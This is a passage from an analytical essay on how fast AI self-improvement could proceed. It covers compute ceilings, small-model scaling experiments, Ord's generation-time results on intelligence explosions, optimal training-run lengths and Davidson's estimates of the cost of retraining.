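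In reply to Davidson, Josephson notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. That may be enough to spot a promising idea without a full-scale run, but is far more than researchers had a few years ago. Josephson's tests used a single small model and left out improvements made after the main training, which often need less computing power.

Some ideas may have looked useless in small models only because nobody tested them carefully enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. Earlier researchers had found these patterns unreliable in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues traced the problem to small models' high sensitivity to the settings developers choose before training,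 such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data. When the team tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they found no reliable pattern. With 64 combinations the pattern was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate, even though the smallest models had only 4 million parameters.

A model of that size trains in under an hour on one chip, so 256 runs take less than eleven days on that chip. The team used the method to study where to place the transformer layers that keep signals within a stable range, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found which placement works better as models grow by testing small models.

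This is good evidence that careful work can replace some computing power, and AI researchers could do a lot of careful work. But Lourie and colleagues found that small errors add up when they use the patterns to predict exact results at larger sizes. Their largest test model had 268 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, a leading model from late 2024, has 671 billion, about 2,500 times as many. They also held the training data fixed and expect research on data to need other methods.

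*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduced a more direct way to measure how well AI systems choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research problems, each system designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. The paper compared how much computing power the AI systems and 24 human experts needed to reach the same score. A system that matches the best human attempt with half the computing power counts as twice as good at choosing experiments.

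In the formula, choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as doubling computing power, and would raise a ceiling of 5.7 to about 11. If AI systems became twice as good at this every three months, the ceiling would rise sixteenfold in a year, and a shortage of chips would matter much less. But the improvement couldn't continue forever, because even a perfect researcher needs some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the systems their research problems, so the test doesn't measure how well they choose what to work on. With only about three experts per problem, the best human attempt may fall well short of what the best researchers at a leading company could do.

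### How high the ceiling would have to be

Under the assumptions behind the table, twenty doublings fit into a year only if the ceiling is at least 41 times the starting speed. With α at 0.5, that requires a ρ above about −0.19 (an elasticity above 0.84). If computing power's share is two thirds, ρ must be above about −0.11. Nobody has shown that ρ is this high, and the factory estimates and the frontier-experiment model both put it far lower. A bounding argument could avoid the problem by proving that better software always yields enough useful experiments, but Davidson and the sceptics disagree about whether it does. As long as a low ceiling remains possible, nobody can guarantee the minimum speed that a one-year bound needs.

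The same uncertainty means the ceiling isn't a proven limit on speed. To rule out twenty doublings in a year, a sceptic would have to show that ρ stays below −0.19 and that AI can't get more out of the experiments each chip can run. The evidence from manufacturing can't show either, and the raw-compute model suggests the opposite.

Companies will probably also keep buying chips during a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If computing power for experiments grew as fast, and useful experiments didn't have to get larger, the ceiling would rise at the same rate. Even starting from a ceiling of 2, abundant AI labour could then complete twenty doublings in just under three years instead of twenty years. If experiments have to grow along with training runs, most of this benefit disappears. Shortages of electricity or money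 could slow the supply of chips within those three years.

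## How short can one round of improvement be?

The growth law assumes that every gain in software adds to the research workforce immediately. In practice, someone has to test the improvement, often train a new model with it, and put that model to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out how the mathematics changes when these steps take time.

### Growth in steps

Rounds of AI improvement can last months, and a smooth curve can then describe progress very badly. The volume also rises in steps when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. But if the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts only about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes the process well enough.

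Suppose AI's ability is A and each three-month round adds A² to it. Starting at 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after fifteen months. If growth is continuous instead, with dA/dt = A² and time measured in rounds, ability becomes infinite after three months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It runs from when an AI starts work on an improvement to when the improved AI starts work on the next one. He took the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions. In Yudkowsky's reactor example, delayed neutrons slowed growth by lengthening the average generation time.

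Doubling time also depends on how much each round achieves:

doubling time = generation time ÷ number of doublings in the round

If a round takes three months and doubles software, the doubling time is three months. If the same round brings a tenfold gain, or about 3.3 doublings, the doubling time is 27 days, and with a thousandfold gain it is nine days. Doubling times could therefore shrink towards zero while every round still took three months. The seventeen-month calculation and Forethought's main model both use doubling times, so neither has a separate figure for the length of a round.

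### When ability can reach infinity

Ord proves that ability reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make ability infinite. If the gains have a finite total, ability stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and ability passes every level by then.

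In Solomonoff's halving series, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, so ability can grow without limit in that time even if each round adds very little. Adding one unit of ability per round is enough, and so is adding 1/n units in the nth round, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no upper limit.

For the same reason, ability never becomes infinite if generation times shrink only as 1/n, however much each round adds. If the first round takes a year, the second six months and the third four months, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4 years, and the total grows without limit as rounds are added.

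If every round takes three months, there are only four rounds a year. If rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length, growth can't be faster than it would be if every round had that length. A minimum round length therefore rules out a mathematical singularity, no matter how large each gain is. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short.

### Between exponential growth and a singularity

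Economists often write the smooth law as dA/dt = kA^r, where r is Ord's exponent. This exponent differs from the returns to software research. Forethought's median values give returns of 1.2 but an exponent of 1.05. Growth is exponential if the exponent is exactly 1, but if it is even slightly higher, ability reaches infinity in finite time.

Ord shows that each doubling of ability can be faster than the last without ability becoming infinite in a finite time. The simplest equation with this property is dA/dt = A log A, which produces doubly exponential growth, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. If the exponent doubles every year, ability goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, 100 million and 10^16. The nth doubling of ability takes roughly 1/n as long as the first, so the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

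| dA/dt is proportional to | Growth | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | linear | no |
| √A | quadratic | no |
| A | exponential | no |
| A log A | doubly exponential | no |
| A log A log(log A) | triply exponential | no |
| A (log A)² | singular | yes |
| A² | singular | yes |

Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each learns a little from the others' work, so that individual output rises with the logarithm of A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation because it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Ord accepts that only a narrow range of smooth equations behaves like this, and that duplicated effort or increasingly scarce ideas could easily push growth out of that range.

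Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time is much more likely if every round takes the same amount of time. It then happens under any rule where doubling ability more than doubles the gain per round. In the A² example, growth in steps is doubly exponential.

No finite run of data can show whether ability will become infinite in a finite time, because that depends on the growth rate at every level of ability. Growth that is slow in the measured range can become much faster beyond it, and fast growth can become slow. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising this way, ability follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It never becomes infinite, but it grows about 1,300-fold in the first year and about three-trillionfold within two.

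A bounding argument doesn't have to settle this question, but it does depend on growth rates at levels AI hasn't reached yet, and Ord's point applies to those rates too. He treats measured returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends also tracking how those returns change and how far generation times can fall.

Infinite ability can also mean less than it seems. Suppose A is the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. A becomes infinite when the AI's reliability reaches 100%, which is impressive but not mysterious. Ord says METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

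### A takeoff can be fast without a singularity

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A minimum generation time makes an explosion impossible by that definition, but takeoff could still be fast.

If every round takes three months and brings a tenfold gain, ability rises 10,000-fold in a year and a millionfold in eighteen months. The first year's gain is enough to cross Davidson's best-guess gap between 20% and full automation of cognitive tasks. The growth rate stays constant throughout, so there is no singularity. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this takeoff only requires progress to run at four times the recent pace.

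A process that is not singular can stay far ahead of a singular one for years, as two of Ord's examples show. Both start with ability A equal to 1. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2^A. This process is not singular, but ability passes 10^600 in a little over two years. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to ability. This process is singular, but ability has only reached about 15 after thirteen years and takes a century to become infinite.

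Working in rounds would slow down Forethought's median case, where research starts at eight times the recent pace, r is 1.2 and p is 0.3. To estimate by how much, we assume that r stays constant and that the AI researchers don't improve during a round. When the round ends, a new model puts all their findings to use. In a three-month first round, they use up easy ideas without gaining any labour, so software improves about 32-fold, compared with about 660-fold if every gain took effect immediately. The next three rounds improve it about 49-fold, 81-fold and 150-fold.

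| Length of each round | Time to find a millionfold improvement | Time until AI with that improvement is at work |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

With no delay, software becomes infinitely good after about eleven months. If each round takes three months, it never does, but after eleven months it is about five million times as good as at the start.

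These times are somewhat optimistic, because a training run may be unable to use ideas that researchers find after it starts. If each run takes up a full three-month round, a new idea has no effect until the next run has started and finished. Finding a millionfold improvement then takes about 15 months instead of 10.

Ord doesn't offer his theorem as reassurance. He points out that even a one-time tenfold speedup from self-improvement would bring a decade's worth of progress each year. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he considers it a credible possibility.

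### How long rounds take now

The best-documented part of a round is the training run, which takes about three months for a leading model. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the time between major releases at one to two years.

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 40% a year across 38 leading language models released after 2020. It also calculated that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that companies would reach this limit around 2027 if the trend continued.

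The limit exists because, if a model has to be ready by a certain date, starting the run earlier gives it more computing time but commits the company to older algorithms and chips. Suppose algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate of g per year. A run of T years then achieves effective training proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Together these make g about 1.4, so the best length is about 8.6 months.

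The same formula implies that companies would want shorter training runs during a takeoff. If algorithms improved eight times as fast and hardware stayed fixed, the best length would fall to about six weeks. This helps a bounding argument, which needs a maximum generation time, because a company that kept to long runs would be training models with outdated methods. But the formula gives only the length that makes the best use of computing power, and a company may have other reasons to train for longer.

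A round also includes work before and after the training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step in a long process. Before it starts, companies run experiments at various scales, generate training data with other models, test which ideas work and train models they never release. They can do some of this while an earlier model is still training. But if each step has to wait for the one before, cutting the final run from three months to one saves only two months per round.

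The generation time for a round of improvement lasts until the new model makes research more productive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore models the whole delay and allows for part of each gain to be lost along the way. If a company takes a month to test a new model and adapt its tools, that month counts toward the generation time.

Other improvements don't require a new model. Developers can give an existing model further training, often called post-training, or make it cheaper to run. They can also change its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. Scaffold changes can take effect within hours. Ord estimates that the shortest of these loops takes seconds. At the other extreme, he estimates that developing a successor to the technology that prints the most advanced chips would take decades.

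A loop that takes one second would run over two million times in a month, but Ord doubts that it would get far. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same, so the gains should soon run out. A compiler that optimises itself once and then gains nothing more is a simple example. How much AI can improve between training runs is therefore important. Davidson leaves these gains out of his calculations, but he thinks they could make a very fast takeoff possible without retraining from scratch.

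### The cost of retraining

Davidson asked whether having to train each new model from scratch would prevent progress from accelerating. He started with N, the number of software doublings it takes for the pace of progress to double. He roughly estimated N at five, with a range from two to more than ten.

If software progress becomes twice as fast but training still takes three months, training takes up a larger share of each round. To make the whole round twice as fast, a company has to halve its training time as well. One doubling of training efficiency is enough, because the company can then train an equally smart model with half the computation, which takes half the time on the same chips. It can't also use that doubling to train a smarter model, so the pace of progress doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five.

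On this account, progress still accelerates, but about 20% more slowly. The limit of the sum for total time rises from 7.7 to 9.2 times the length of the first doubling. Retraining matters more when feedback is very strong. If N is 1, retraining raises it to 2, and the limit rises by about 70%.

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, which gave much longer delays. In both, AI has just automated all AI research, and software progress is already about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. In one model, every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half of the computing power goes to research and half to continuously training the AI, after a first training run of either 100 or 30 days. The table gives the months until software becomes infinitely good in each model.

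| Doublings needed to double the pace (N) | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Davidson attributes the gap between these results and the 20% figure to how suddenly automation arrives. The 20% figure is for a scenario in which companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over research. In the spreadsheets' scenario, AI takes over research while training runs are still long.

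Davidson concluded that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months, but he allowed for two exceptions. Companies might have cut training runs to a month or less by then, or improvements that don't require retraining might be large. His conclusion tentatively limits how fast takeoff could be, but it doesn't set an upper bound on how long takeoff could last.

Davidson and Houlden's later simulation, in Forethought's study of how quick and big an explosion would be, replaces N with N + 1 throughout. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year is 57% with this change and 56% without it, and for ten years of progress it is 19% with the change and 17% without. Retraining seems to make fast progress very slightly more likely, probably because the adjustment works in both directions. When progress slows, the company can let training take longer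 and use the efficiency gains for better models, which also makes the slowdown gentler.

The effect is also small because feedback is weak in the median case. Davidson's estimate that N is five applies to cases where progress accelerates, with r at about 2.5. If r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, N is 20, and raising it to 21 makes almost no difference. Davidson and Houlden also say that their estimate of the initial speed-up already includes the time to train new systems.

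None of these calculations includes a minimum training time, so software can still become infinitely good in them. The N + 1 rule lets companies halve the length of training as often as they like, and the spreadsheet's AI trains continuously, so it never has to wait for a run to finish before it improves. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't spread training across enough chips working in parallel. Halving the computation doesn't shorten a run if the remaining steps have to happen one after another.

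### When rounds stop getting shorter

Ord expects generation times to fall a long way and then stop falling. If each round improves AI by a fixed percentage, progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, then becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, once the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

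That limit may be lower than the highest possible level of intelligence. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, a lack of training data for some skills, and weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Progress could therefore level off before AI reaches superintelligence, however short the rounds are.

During the fast exponential phase, the speed depends on the minimum generation time and the gain per round. Twenty doublings in a year would require each round to improve software 32-fold if rounds took three months, about 3.2-fold if they took one month and about 1.3-fold if they took one week. Showing that takeoff can't exceed a certain speed requires a minimum generation time and a maximum gain per round. Showing that takeoff must finish within a certain time requires a maximum generation time and a minimum gain per round, and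 both have to hold until takeoff ends.

Outsiders know little about either quantity. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. These reports would show whether rounds are getting shorter, but they couldn't show the minimum until companies came close to it.
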